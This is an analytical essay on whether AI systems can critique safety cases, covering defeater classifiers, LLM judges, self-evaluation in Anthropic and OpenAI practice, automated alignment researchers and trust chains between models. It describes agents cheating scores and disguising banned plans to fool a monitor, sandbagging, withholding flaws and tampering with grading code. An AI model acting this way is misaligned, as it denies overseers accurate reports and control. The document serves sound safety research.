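Rohlinger and colleagues propose using software instead of the reviewers, who disagreed with each other. A language model turns the text of each defeater into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A simple classifier uses the embedding to predict whether the reviewers would give the "what" and "why" parts a 0, 1 or 2. A second classifier combines that prediction with information from the graph of the argument, such as whether the defeater refers to an identifiable element and how similar its wording is to that element and to the claims above it.

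They trained the classifiers on 74 defeaters, nearly all of which the two reviewers had scored identically, and tested them mainly on 92 that the reviewers had scored differently. The average F1 score was 0.84 out of a possible 1. F1 combines a classifier's precision with the share of each category that it finds.

The 0.84 is less impressive than it looks. Against either reviewer alone, the same classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69. The 0.84 apparently counts a prediction as correct if it matches either reviewer, since it could hardly be so much higher otherwise. When two reviewers disagree and nearly all their scores are 1s and 2s, almost any answer will match one of them. The classifier gave 40 of the 42 disputed cruise control defeaters a 2 for their "why". The published score counts and kappa imply that a program that always answered 2 would have matched at least one reviewer on 40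 of the 42.

Rohlinger and colleagues base their claim that the method is objective on a comparison of kappas. On the disputed defeaters, the reviewers' kappa for "why" was −0.50 in the cruise control case and −0.40 in the CERN case, while the classifier's kappa with each reviewer was between −0.09 and 0.10. Rohlinger's team describes this as an improvement of about 40 per cent, but the reviewers' kappas are so low because the team had selected defeaters on which the reviewers disagreed. The classifier's near-zero kappas mean that it agreed with each reviewer about as often as chance would predict.

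A better classifier would have the same problem, because it would still learn from defeaters on which two people agreed. At best, it would predict what such people would agree on, including any mistake they share. Whether the radar's failures are predictable depends on the radar, and can't be determined from the objection's wording or its place in the diagram. People could easily mistake the software's consistent scores for objective ones.

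The proposed measures of relevance and novelty have a similar weakness. A defeater counts as relevant if its embedding resembles those of the elements in the case, and as novel if its embedding differs from those of existing defeaters. A defeater that only rewords a claim could therefore score high on relevance, and one about an unrelated machine could score high on novelty. Rohlinger and colleagues concede that their models lack human understanding of context and sometimes miss important domain information.

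The "where" score may be the most useful part of their system, though it is the simplest. The system searches the text for a reference such as "Child Claims 5000" and checks it against the case. On the disputed CERN defeaters, the resulting scores agreed with each reviewer's (κ = 0.35 and 0.40) more than the reviewers' scores agreed with each other (0.16). The same search could be used to send back defeaters that name no claim, so that engineers don't spend time on them.

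### Detailed reviews that were only moderately useful

A more ambitious approach is to let a language model review the whole case. *LLMs as Judges* tested this with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four cases from medicine, cars and computing. The models applied four review criteria from the GSN standard: whether a reader can follow the argument, whether it is well formed, whether it is expressed completely and clearly, and whether it survives criticism. For the last criterion, the models had to look for defeaters.

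The researchers tried three prompts: a plain one, one with step-by-step instructions, and one that added an example of a finished review. They ran every combination five times, producing 960 reviews. They could not calculate precision or coverage because no public list of the correct findings exists. Instead, one assessor rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful it was. A colleague had helped set the rating guidelines after both of them rated a sample.

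These are the average ratings for the search for defeaters, using the prompt with instructions and an example:

| Model | Informative | Coherent | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 1.30 | 2.70 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.20 | 2.35 | 3.55 |

Every model's objections were rated almost as informative as the scale allows, but none were rated better than moderately useful. With the plain prompt, the usefulness ratings were worse, between 3.40 and 4.55. Better instructions improved both ratings, but evidently helped more with detail than with usefulness. All these models are well behind those available now. A newer one would probably make fewer outright mistakes, but a detailed review still won't necessarily be useful.

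One of DeepSeek-R1's defeaters shows how this can happen. In a safety case for Baidu software that predicts how traffic will move, the same test logs support two claims, one about design and one about operation. DeepSeek-R1 objected that the logs may not support both claims if they don't cover both adequately. The objection is specific and correct as far as it goes, but the engineer still has to open the logs to find out whether they cover both.

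Other objections were wrong or irrelevant. In a safety case for an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to patients, two different claims are labelled G3. Only one has evidence under it, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that neither had any. Other objections were about outside documents that the researchers hadn't been able to give the models. Those objections wouldn't help an engineer who has the documents.

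Anyone can list all the duplicate labels by hand, so it is possible to measure coverage for this one kind of flaw. The models consistently found at least half of the duplicates, but they did not consistently find all of them. It is a little worrying that they missed any, since spotting a repeated label takes no engineering judgement.

The models also scored each case out of five, and mostly judged the cases moderately correct. Their average scores were similar, but they showed almost no agreement. Values of Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two raters, were between −0.16 and 0.15, and most were negative. A company that asked a second model to confirm the first one's verdict would have learned very little.

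### The NASA critique and the best reply to it

Graydon and Lehman doubt that any of these evaluation methods shows what safety engineers need to know. Only eight of the 14 works they surveyed described a study of whether the model was good at the task, and Graydon and Lehman object to each kind of study.

Some studies quizzed a model about notation. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers are online and that these studies confuse the diagram with the argument it represents. A model may know that a claim can have several sub-claims without being able to tell whether a particular set of them supports it. Other studies checked whether a model could reproduce what people had written, which assumes that the human version was worth copying. Studies that compared models or prompts could identify the best of those tested, but they used much the same human-made baselines. Graydon and Lehman conclude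 that there is no evidence of an ability that generalises to full safety arguments in any domain.

They also describe language models using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, which is speech produced without regard for the truth. On their account, a model reproduces patterns from its training data without knowing where those patterns apply. They therefore expect models to struggle with unusual cases and to repeat the faults in their training examples.

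Their criticism that published "defeaters" are sometimes just failure conditions, such as a loss of power, also affects how researchers should count defeaters. Suppose a critic lists 40 ways a machine could break, and the engineers' hazard analysis already contains 35 of them. Only five are new, even if the other 35 are valid. If none of the 40 concerns the reasoning from the evidence to the claims, the critic has done little to test the argument.

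Viger, who spoke at the same 2025 meeting, offers the best reply to the complaint about truth, which is that the method treats defeaters as questions for engineers to review and never as conclusions about the argument. The reply is good because a question can be worth asking whatever produced it. The drone's designers could benefit from looking into birds even if GPT-3.5 had no regard for the truth about them.

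An overlooked hazard is a valid rebutting defeater, so the charge about hazards is weaker than it first appears. The engineers who wrote the CERN case also listed a loss of power among their own defeaters, so the confusion, if it is one, didn't start with language models. The test is whether the hazard analysis already includes the objection. Researchers could remove the objections it already includes before calculating precision, but none of the experiments described so far reports doing so. Hazard analysis is much less developed for AI models than for aviation, so a list of possible failures might add more to an AI safety case. It would still not test the inference from a set of scores to a claim about what the model can do.

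Viger's reply does not address the critique's points about people. Graydon and Lehman argue that what matters is the performance of the complete system, including the people who supervise the model, and that experiments should study those people directly. They list 14 open questions about how language models would affect the safety process, including whether people would still notice counterevidence and whether certification would cost less in total. An accurate score for each objection would not answer either question.

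### The cost of a long list

Reading a list of objections takes little time, but investigating them may take much more. If an engineer needed 15 minutes (an invented figure) to decide whether an objection has merit, the 171 defeaters would take about 43 hours. At a precision of 25 per cent, that is one hour for each confirmed doubt, which is time well spent. But 15 minutes will settle only the easy ones. Viger's objection about incorrect sensor inputs might require new tests. Six of the works that Graydon and Lehman surveyed gave cost as a motive for using language models. Graydon and Lehman doubt the savings, because the model may save some typing while the engineers still have to do the thinking. *LLMs as Judges* likewise warns that filtering and refining the output could make a case more expensive to develop.

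Assurance 2.0 makes a long list of objections harder to handle, because every objection counts against the case until somebody has investigated it. Attaching 171 at once could suspend most of the case, and authors with a deadline would be tempted to dismiss them in bulk. It is more sensible to sort the list first, but the sorting will make mistakes too. If three of the objections are serious and the sorter has an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping each one, the chance that it keeps all three is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent.

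It would help to have an independent engineer recheck a random sample of the rejects. Suppose the sorter has rejected 128 of the 171, and five of the rejects were serious. A sample of 50 would include at least one of the five about 92 per cent of the time. Rechecking 50 would take another day or two at the rate above, and it would show whether the sorting had gone badly wrong. The check only works if the engineer can recognise a serious objection and, judging by the kappas for "why", two engineers might not agree on which objections are serious.

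A long list of objections can also make people too confident. A safety case that answers all 171 of its recorded objections looks severely tested, and would score 171|171 in the i|n notation of eliminative argumentation, with no identified doubt remaining. That score means little if many of the objections are the same one in different words, because answering ten versions of "the sensor may be wrong" removes only one doubt. *CoDefeater* found redundant defeaters in GPT-3.5's output.

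Relying on a model for objections may also leave the people who write the case with a poorer understanding of their system. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, distinguishes between people who produce good cases because they struggle and people who produce them despite struggling. A model that supplies objections removes some of the struggle, which does no harm if the struggle is only an obstacle. But if engineers come to understand their system by struggling, they may finish with a longer list of objections and know less about what is missing from it. In the sabotage case, they might answer every question about logs, versions and sample sizes without asking whether the model being tested had deliberately underperformed.

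## What AI systems do in alignment cases now, and what is planned

In the experiments described so far, language models only criticised safety cases for engineered systems such as colliders, cars and drones. AI developers already use their models to repair the software that tests new models, grade the results, attack the barriers that are supposed to contain models, and train other models to behave better. A misaligned model could influence a safety case through any of these jobs, though some would give it more influence than others.

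### Critic, author, producer of evidence, assessor

An AI critic searches for defeaters in a safety case that someone else has written. A misaligned critic can withhold a serious defeater or bury it among dozens of trivial ones. It can't alter the evidence or the wording of the case, and people can still search for defeaters themselves. The main danger is that they will search less hard because the critic reported none.

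An AI author drafts all or part of the case, choosing which claims to make, which evidence to cite and which inferences to leave unwritten. In the sabotage example, a misaligned author could define sabotage so narrowly that the tests appear to cover all of it, or leave out an incident from the model's trial use. Every sentence in the case might still be true, so a reviewer would have to notice what was missing. GPT-3.5 typically failed to notice unstated assumptions.

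A producer of evidence builds the evaluations, runs them, grades the answers or analyses the scores. Authors and critics usually take its output as given, so a misaligned producer could mislead both. For example, one altered line in a grading program could record successful sabotage as failure, and the resulting scores would look normal. Such interference leaves traces in the program, but someone has to read and understand the code to find them.

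An AI assessor judges whether the next model is safe enough, and people rely at least partly on its verdict. A misaligned assessor might approve a successor that shares its aims. That successor could then assess the model after it, so the harm could extend to later safety cases.

The same model can fill several of these roles, sometimes in a safety case about itself. A model that wrote the grading program is a poor choice for finding faults in it, whether accidental or deliberate.

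### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own tests

With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on the model's testing and behaviour. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic discloses that its staff used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Opus 4.6 therefore helped produce evidence about itself.

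Anthropic acknowledges the risk that a misaligned model could influence the infrastructure meant to measure its capabilities. It did not consider this risk significant for Opus 4.6 because it believes that models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it found no evidence of such goals in this model. Anthropic also warns that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, staff may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

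The lack of evidence is less reassuring because Opus 4.6 took part in the testing. If any of the code it debugged was used to search for misaligned goals, the result depends partly on the model having done that debugging honestly. Anthropic's general confidence in its training methods doesn't depend on Opus 4.6 in this way, but it is a judgement about a whole class of models and could be wrong about a particular one.

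A model could also look weaker than it is without falsifying anything. In one automated evaluation, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (the software that organises the model's work and gives it tools) as with the standard one. A model that wanted a low score could leave the standard scaffold unimproved, which would look like an ordinary oversight. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without being noticed by automated monitors, a skill relevant to tampering with code.

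Some of Anthropic's procedures limit the danger. Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model from different points in training and used the highest score any of them achieved. This would help if one snapshot underperformed on purpose, but not if all of them ran on the same faulty software. Its internal Alignment Stress Testing team also reviewed and criticised the capability report, and the chief executive and another senior officer were responsible for the final decision.

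Automated scores could no longer settle whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The model had roughly reached the benchmark thresholds set in advance for ruling this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey. None of the 16 participants thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones. Such a judgement is harder to corrupt through a grading program, but it depends on the accuracy of the staff's impressions.

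Anthropic's policy requires something close to an alignment case once a model crosses that threshold. The company must identify the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it has reduced them to an acceptable level. Because it was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic prepared a sabotage risk report. It had already piloted the format, sending the pilot draft to its own stress-testing team and to METR, an outside evaluation organisation (Anthropic, 2025). In these documents, the formal critics are people, and the model is involved earlier, in producing the evidence.

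The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* describes most of the card's contents as "Claude evaluating Claude" with little or no human supervision. This slightly overstates it, because Anthropic also drew on expert trials, outside testers and the staff survey, but its alignment assessment did use automated audits to examine thousands of transcripts. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* praises Anthropic's transparency but complains that the company acknowledged the circularity without resolving it. The complaint is fair, because disclosing how a model helped with its own tests doesn't make the results more independent of the model. The practice seems to have continued, since *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* reports that the evaluators of that later model came largely from its own family.

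### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

OpenAI turned to safety cases after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

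The September guidelines assign the critic's role to a person. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary on a Chinese financial news site, another team member must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk. The team running the training has to respond. A group of senior leaders then reviews the case, and any of them can veto the run. This is close to what Haddon-Cave wanted after the Nimrod crash, because someone is explicitly assigned to ask what might be unsafe.

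Under the guidelines, AI agents also find and repair training environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* adds that people are to review the training data. The manual review is important because a misaligned agent could leave in place an environment that rewards deception. It would then be helping to shape the model that the safety case is about, which could do more harm than distorting a test score.

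The guidelines also call for using snapshots from frontier training runs to attack the sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments for training and testing. By November, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models continuously trying to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries and contact agents they were supposed to be isolated from. Testing with strong models is sensible because a sandbox that has withstood only weak attackers may not contain more capable ones.

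However, a failed escape does not prove that the sandbox is secure, because the model may have held back, as in the sabotage case. If a model does escape, engineers can see the hole and close it, whatever the model's goal was. A safety case could reasonably count every hole that a model reports, but it should give much less weight to a report that there are none.

OpenAI also relies on other protections, including monitoring. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the company as saying that outside assessors will complement its safety cases.

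### Automated alignment researchers

A more ambitious project had models devise training to make other models safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated alignment researchers. These agents tried to train small open models out of ten known failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

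Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, read the agent's code and rejected forbidden shortcuts such as training on the test data. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one specialised processor, and a separate evaluator scored the outcome. The agents could see one another's results and build on them. They continued for up to 48 hours or until their results stopped improving.

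For each benchmark b, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

The evaluator combined three to five of these shares using a geometric mean. For example, shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would give (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4)^(1/3) = 0.2. A method that left even one benchmark no better got an overall score of zero. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but only a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points was certain to count.

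For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains also appeared in models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly persisted in Petri, an automated audit in which one model converses with another to provoke bad behaviour. A Claude model was both auditor and judge in those audits, so models from one family proposed the methods, checked the code and graded the behaviour.

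### What the human comparison measured

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

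The comparison favoured the agents, because they saw a score after every attempt and could revise their methods, while the people submitted an idea and could not revise it. The best automated result was also the highest of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. As a hypothetical example, if 150 equally good methods had random measurement errors with a standard deviation of three points, the top scorer would look about eight points better than it was. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the test of general abilities and scored above zero.

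Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They conclude only that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. The costs favour this arrangement, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and they paid the researchers $150. In a separate test, starting an agent with a human idea made no clear difference to its results.

### Why good scores don't make a good critic

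These experiments are encouraging for alignment research whose results can be scored. An agent could try a bad method, see a low score and move on. A model judging a safety case gets no such feedback. Suppose it decides that another model's failure on a set of sabotage tasks is enough to show that the other model is harmless. No held-out benchmark can show whether that inference is sound, and the two reviewers of the cruise control defeaters barely agreed on whether the stated reasons were good.

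People had also named the ten failures in advance and chosen benchmarks for them. The most valuable defeater in a safety case may concern a failure that nobody has named. Chen and colleagues note that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. They also accept that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, a limitation that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute consider dangerous.

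They found that when agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A higher score reliably meant better behaviour only when there were several good measures of the same failure. This makes the difficulty worse for judging arguments, where it is hard to find even one good measure. A model trained to write reviews that human graders like might learn to produce the detailed, moderately useful objections that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were already producing.

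The project also showed, on a small scale, what can go wrong when a model argues for its own work. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a banned plan. One agent wanted to use a pattern that resembled the test and reasoned that "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough.

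Chen and colleagues did not report any method from these attempts as a winner, and 39 is a small share. But the agents' papers were short arguments that a method was legitimate, and in a few of them the agent deliberately wrote to get past the critic. The monitors found the evidence partly in the agents' written reasoning. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the same monitoring might find much less if an agent were.

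### Plans to hand over the work

People who want to automate alignment research generally think time is short. If models increasingly build their successors, human safety researchers may not be able to keep up. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer for its article *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* that without this automation humanity could be "left in the dust".

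Jan Leike has held a version of this plan for years. In 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever led a team at OpenAI whose stated goal was "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". They argued that people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so methods that depend on human supervision would eventually fail. Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, still doesn't think anyone is ready to align such systems. He thinks it is much easier to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it. That model would then work on aligning the smarter systems.

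One advantage of the plan is that people would only have to judge a system about as capable as themselves. But an alignment case would have to show that the model met the demanding standard of "trust more than ourselves". Leike himself says the field is still working on "easy mode" because current models aren't really superhuman. Seth Herd, a researcher at the Astera Institute, is more sceptical and thinks good behaviour in limited assistant roles is very little evidence of how a model will behave when it is more capable and works independently.

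Joe Carlsmith, now also at Anthropic, believes that automating alignment research will be crucial, and has written an essay called *Can we safely automate alignment research?* The main difficulty, as he puts it in a quote in Transformer, is that AIs capable and empowered enough to help meaningfully "would also be in a position to disempower humanity". People would therefore need to achieve a good deal of alignment before they could use such systems safely. The plan isn't hopeless, because getting useful help may require less alignment than superintelligence would, but people can't rely on these systems for the whole argument that using them is safe.

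Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* concerns the same handover, which is difficult to do safely. A developer would need some way to tell when a model is ready. The researchers Transformer asked knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently, and of no agreement on what would be good enough. Existing tests of trustworthiness mostly cover things like privacy and stereotyping, and don't establish whether a model will admit uncertainty or report a flaw that reflects badly on it.

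Present practice is still some way from full handover. Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton describe four levels of automation. Transformer places the established uses, such as models that monitor other models' reasoning, at the lowest level, where people design the procedure and models carry out many of the tasks. The automated researchers went further by choosing their own methods, but people still chose the failures, benchmarks and rules.

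### One model vouches for the next

If developers hand over assessment as well as research to AI systems, the safety of the latest model will depend on a chain of assessments in which people vet the first model, the first helps them assess the second, the second helps with the third, and so on.

Chen and colleagues have tried something like a single link, but with training as the task. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in around 60 hours. After training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made the model more likely to recognise tests, which would have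 been an easy way to raise the score without improving the model's behaviour outside tests.

This is promising for the idea that a weaker model can help align a stronger one. But this was only one step, and people set up the audit used to judge whether it worked. In a long chain of such steps, models would increasingly set up the audits too.

Call a link sound if the model it approves really is trustworthy enough to help assess the next. If each link is sound with probability 0.95, and the links are independent, the probability that ten in a row are all sound is

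0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The figure of 0.95 is only an illustration, but at that figure the probability that all the links in a chain of twenty are sound is about 0.36. To be 95 per cent sure of all the links in a chain of ten, a developer would need each one to be sound with a probability of about 0.995. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* puts the time between Anthropic's releases at a month or two, and at that rate a chain could reach ten links in less than two years.

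The links would not really be independent, which could make the result better or worse. If every link relies on the same training method, then either the method works and most links are sound, or it has a hidden flaw and many links fail together. The chance that all ten hold might then be well above 60 per cent, but any failure would affect more of the links. Another kind of dependence, in which an unsound model makes the next link more likely to fail, is plainly bad because one early mistake can ruin every link after it.

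The first model in the chain is therefore especially important, and people have to vet it without AI help, since otherwise the chain would need another model before it. This may already be difficult. Opus 4.6 helped to debug its own tests, and by the time a developer wants to hand over alignment research, its staff may be used to working with models at every stage. They would have to start with an older, simpler model or examine a current one with tools and evaluations they had checked by hand. An older model is easier to examine but less able to assess a much stronger successor.

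### Can later models repair earlier mistakes?

The best objection to the 60 per cent calculation is that it treats every mistake as permanent. Later models should be better at finding flaws, so a future assessor might reread the code from 2026, find a bug that everybody had missed and have the developer repeat the tests. The developer needs the latest model to be trustworthy, which doesn't strictly require every earlier link to have been sound.

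A simple extension of the calculation allows for repair. Let s be the chance that the current link is sound. Suppose that after a sound link the next is sound with probability 0.95, as before, and that after an unsound one the process recovers with probability r. Then

next s = 0.95 × s + r × (1 − s).

Starting from a first model that people have vetted correctly, the chance that the tenth link is sound depends heavily on r:

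| Chance of recovery after an unsound link (r) | Chance that the tenth link is sound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 |

If recovery is common, a long chain is not much worse than a single link. The reply is strong for honest mistakes because a bug in a grading program, a mislabelled dataset or a badly chosen statistic remains on file, and a more capable reader has no reason to ignore it. Good records would help, and OpenAI's guidelines require developers to store the agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter.

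The chance of recovery is probably much lower if the unsound link produced a misaligned model. That model could favour a successor with similar aims, or train it to have them. The successor might be able to find the original error but not report it. Greater ability makes this worse, because it also makes a model better at appearing well behaved. A developer therefore can't assume that r is high just because each model is more capable than the last.

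Models may pass on their blind spots to later models even without deliberately concealing anything. Transformer compares this to the telephone game, because an instruction to check work carefully might gradually become an instruction to make work look carefully checked. Each assessor would then find the next model's habits normal. People could interrupt this by testing some models themselves, from outside the chain, but only if they still had the skills and time.

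The calculation gives the chance that the tenth model is trustworthy, but leaves out anything an untrustworthy fourth model did before someone discovered the problem. Problems can go uncorrected for a long time, as Transformer's comparison with Alzheimer's research shows. An influential 2006 paper contained clear evidence of fraud, yet researchers followed the theory it supported for nearly 20 years. This happened even though the scientists were human, worked in many separate institutions and could have checked one another's results. Alzheimer's research also moves only as fast as people can run biology experiments, whereas a chain of AI models could go through several generations before anyone reopened the first safety case.

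## The circularity argument, premise by premise

It doesn't take a chain of ten models to run into this difficulty, because one model reviewing its own safety case is enough. Suppose the model that failed the sabotage tasks reads the case about itself, lists a dozen small faults and reports nothing serious. The developer would like to count this in the case's favour. The argument against doing so has four steps:

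1. The safety case concludes that the subject model is not dangerously misaligned.
2. The model's failure to find more defeaters supports the case only if the model would report the serious ones it could find.
3. The reason to expect it to report them is that it is not misaligned.
4. So the support assumes the conclusion.

The argument is itself an undercutting defeater, so it gives no reason to think the model is misaligned. A safety case with other evidence loses only the support that came from the self-review.

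If the critic is a copy of the subject model, the argument applies unchanged. If the critic is an unrelated model, the developer still has to show that the critic is not misaligned, but this is a different claim from the conclusion, so the developer can support it without circular reasoning. A related model from the same developer falls in between, because whatever made one model misaligned may have affected the other.

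### Cases that argue from inability

Some safety cases reach conclusions that could be true even of a thoroughly misaligned model. The sabotage case, for example, concludes that the model *cannot* covertly sabotage its developer. Trusting the model's self-review of such a case on the grounds that the model is not misaligned would be optimistic, but it would not assume the conclusion.

However, a developer who makes no claim about the model's aims needs another reason to expect an honest review. The obvious one is that the model is unable to deceive people. The usual evidence for that would be that it did badly when evaluators asked it to deceive someone. But, as with the sabotage tasks, the model may have failed on purpose. Inferring inability from its poor results assumes that it wasn't deceiving the evaluators, so this argument is circular too.

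A developer can avoid this circularity with evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. One source is the training described earlier, in which the model is rewarded for succeeding at the tasks and still fails. Another is snapshots of the model from earlier in training. If none of them showed an ability to deceive either, a model that is hiding the ability must have started hiding it before ever showing it. That is possible but considerably less likely than simple inability, at least for weak models.

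Even good evidence that a model can't commit sabotage is only weak evidence that it can't withhold a defeater. To sabotage the company's code, a model has to write a flaw, disguise it and get it past a monitor, whereas almost any critic that can find a defeater can leave it out of a list. But the model may be unable to hide its decision to do so. If it can solve hard problems only by writing out its reasoning, a monitor might see in that reasoning that it noticed a serious flaw in the safety case and then dropped it. An argument from inability would therefore have to establish that the model can't find serious flaws in the safety case without leaving such traces, which is a narrower claim than "cannot deceive" and easier to test.

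The developer wants a critic that is strong enough to find serious defeaters but too weak to conceal them. Some current models may fit that description, but such models will probably become harder to find, because the skills that make a model a good critic also help it predict what its reviewers will notice.

### Findings and silence

The circularity argument applies only to flaws the model fails to report, because people can check the objections it does report without trusting it. If the model objects that the evaluators tested an earlier version of the system, an engineer can look up the version number. If the objection is correct, the safety case has a flaw, whatever the model's aim in raising it. But when an untrusted model reports no flaws, people learn very little about whether the case is sound.

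The contrast isn't perfect, because some objections are hard to check. Suppose the subject model reports that it failed the sabotage tasks on purpose. This might be a confession, or the model might be repeating a scenario common in its training data. The report would justify pausing the release to investigate, but investigators couldn't settle the matter by looking something up.

A critic can also mislead reviewers when all its objections are true and it withholds none of them, because reviewers have limited time and will roughly follow the critic's priorities. Suppose the critic lists 100 valid objections, one of them fatal, and the reviewers can investigate 20 before the release decision. If the fatal objection is at a random place in the list, they have a 20 per cent chance of reaching it. If the critic puts it in 90th place and calls it a gap in the documentation, they will work down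 the list and run out of time before they reach it.

A reviewer who has seen the critic catch a wrong date and a mislabelled log may also come to regard it as thorough and honest, and then treat the lack of other findings as stronger evidence that the rest of the safety case is sound. But a misaligned model could report such harmless errors without hindering its goals, so aligned and misaligned models would both report them. These reports are therefore poor evidence that the critic would disclose serious flaws.

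A true objection can also make the case worse. For example, only one of the sabotage tasks might be realistic enough for the model to mistake it for ordinary work, and the evaluators might have documented it badly. The critic correctly objects to the documentation. If the authors drop the task to remove this open defeater, they also lose their best test. Whenever an objection leads the authors to delete a test or loosen a monitor, somebody should ask what that test or monitor might have caught.

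Engineers can safely use each finding once they have checked it, but they shouldn't rely on the AI critic's ranking, choice of emphasis or proposed repairs.

### How much silence is worth

The argument treats honest reporting as all or nothing, but a critic might report some serious flaws and not others. Let p be the chance, before the review, that the case has a fatal flaw, and let r be the chance that the critic reports such a flaw if there is one. Assume for now that the critic never raises a false alarm. It will then be silent if there is no fatal flaw, which has probability 1 − p, or if there is one and it goes unreported, which has probability p(1 − r). These add up to 1 − pr, so by Bayes' rule

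P(flaw | silence) = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

As an invented example, a safety case might have a 30 per cent prior probability of containing a fatal flaw. If the critic reports 80 per cent of fatal flaws and reports none in this case, the probability falls to 0.06 / 0.76, or about 8 per cent. If it reports only 10 per cent of them, the probability is 0.27 / 0.97, or about 28 per cent, so the review has barely reduced it.

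| Share of fatal flaws the critic reports (r) | Chance of a fatal flaw after silence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 8% |
| 0.98 | just under 1% |

As the last row shows, a developer who starts with a 30 per cent chance of a fatal flaw and wants the critic's silence alone to bring that below 1 per cent needs a critic that misses or withholds only about one fatal flaw in 50.

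Real critics raise false alarms, but the formula still holds if engineers reliably investigate and refute them, because "silence" can then mean that no fatal objection survived investigation.

r can be low because the critic misses the flaw or because it notices the flaw and withholds it. The difference doesn't matter for a single review, but it matters a lot if the developer repeats the review. Suppose a weak critic has an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing the flaw each time. Ten reviews that don't report a flaw then lower the chance of a fatal flaw from 30 per cent to about 13 per cent. If the critic notices the flaw every time and consistently withholds it, repeating the review provides no further evidence.

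Using a single figure for r has a worse problem. If the fatal flaw is that the model is misaligned, the relevant reporting rate is that of a misaligned model, even if the model would otherwise report flaws reliably. Suppose the 30 per cent consists of a 20 per cent chance of an ordinary fatal flaw, such as tests on the wrong version, and a 10 per cent chance that the model is misaligned. Suppose also that an aligned model would report 80 per cent of ordinary flaws, and a misaligned one would reveal its misalignment 10 per cent of the time.

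| Situation | Chance before the review | Chance that the critic is silent | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not misaligned, and the case is sound | 70% | 1 | 84% |
| Not misaligned, but the case has an ordinary fatal flaw | 20% | 0.2 | 5% |
| Misaligned | 10% | 0.9 | 11% |

The total chance of a fatal flaw has fallen from 30 per cent to about 16 per cent, entirely because ordinary flaws have become less likely. The chance that the model is misaligned has risen slightly, because silence is more likely from a misaligned model (0.9) than on average across all three situations (0.83).

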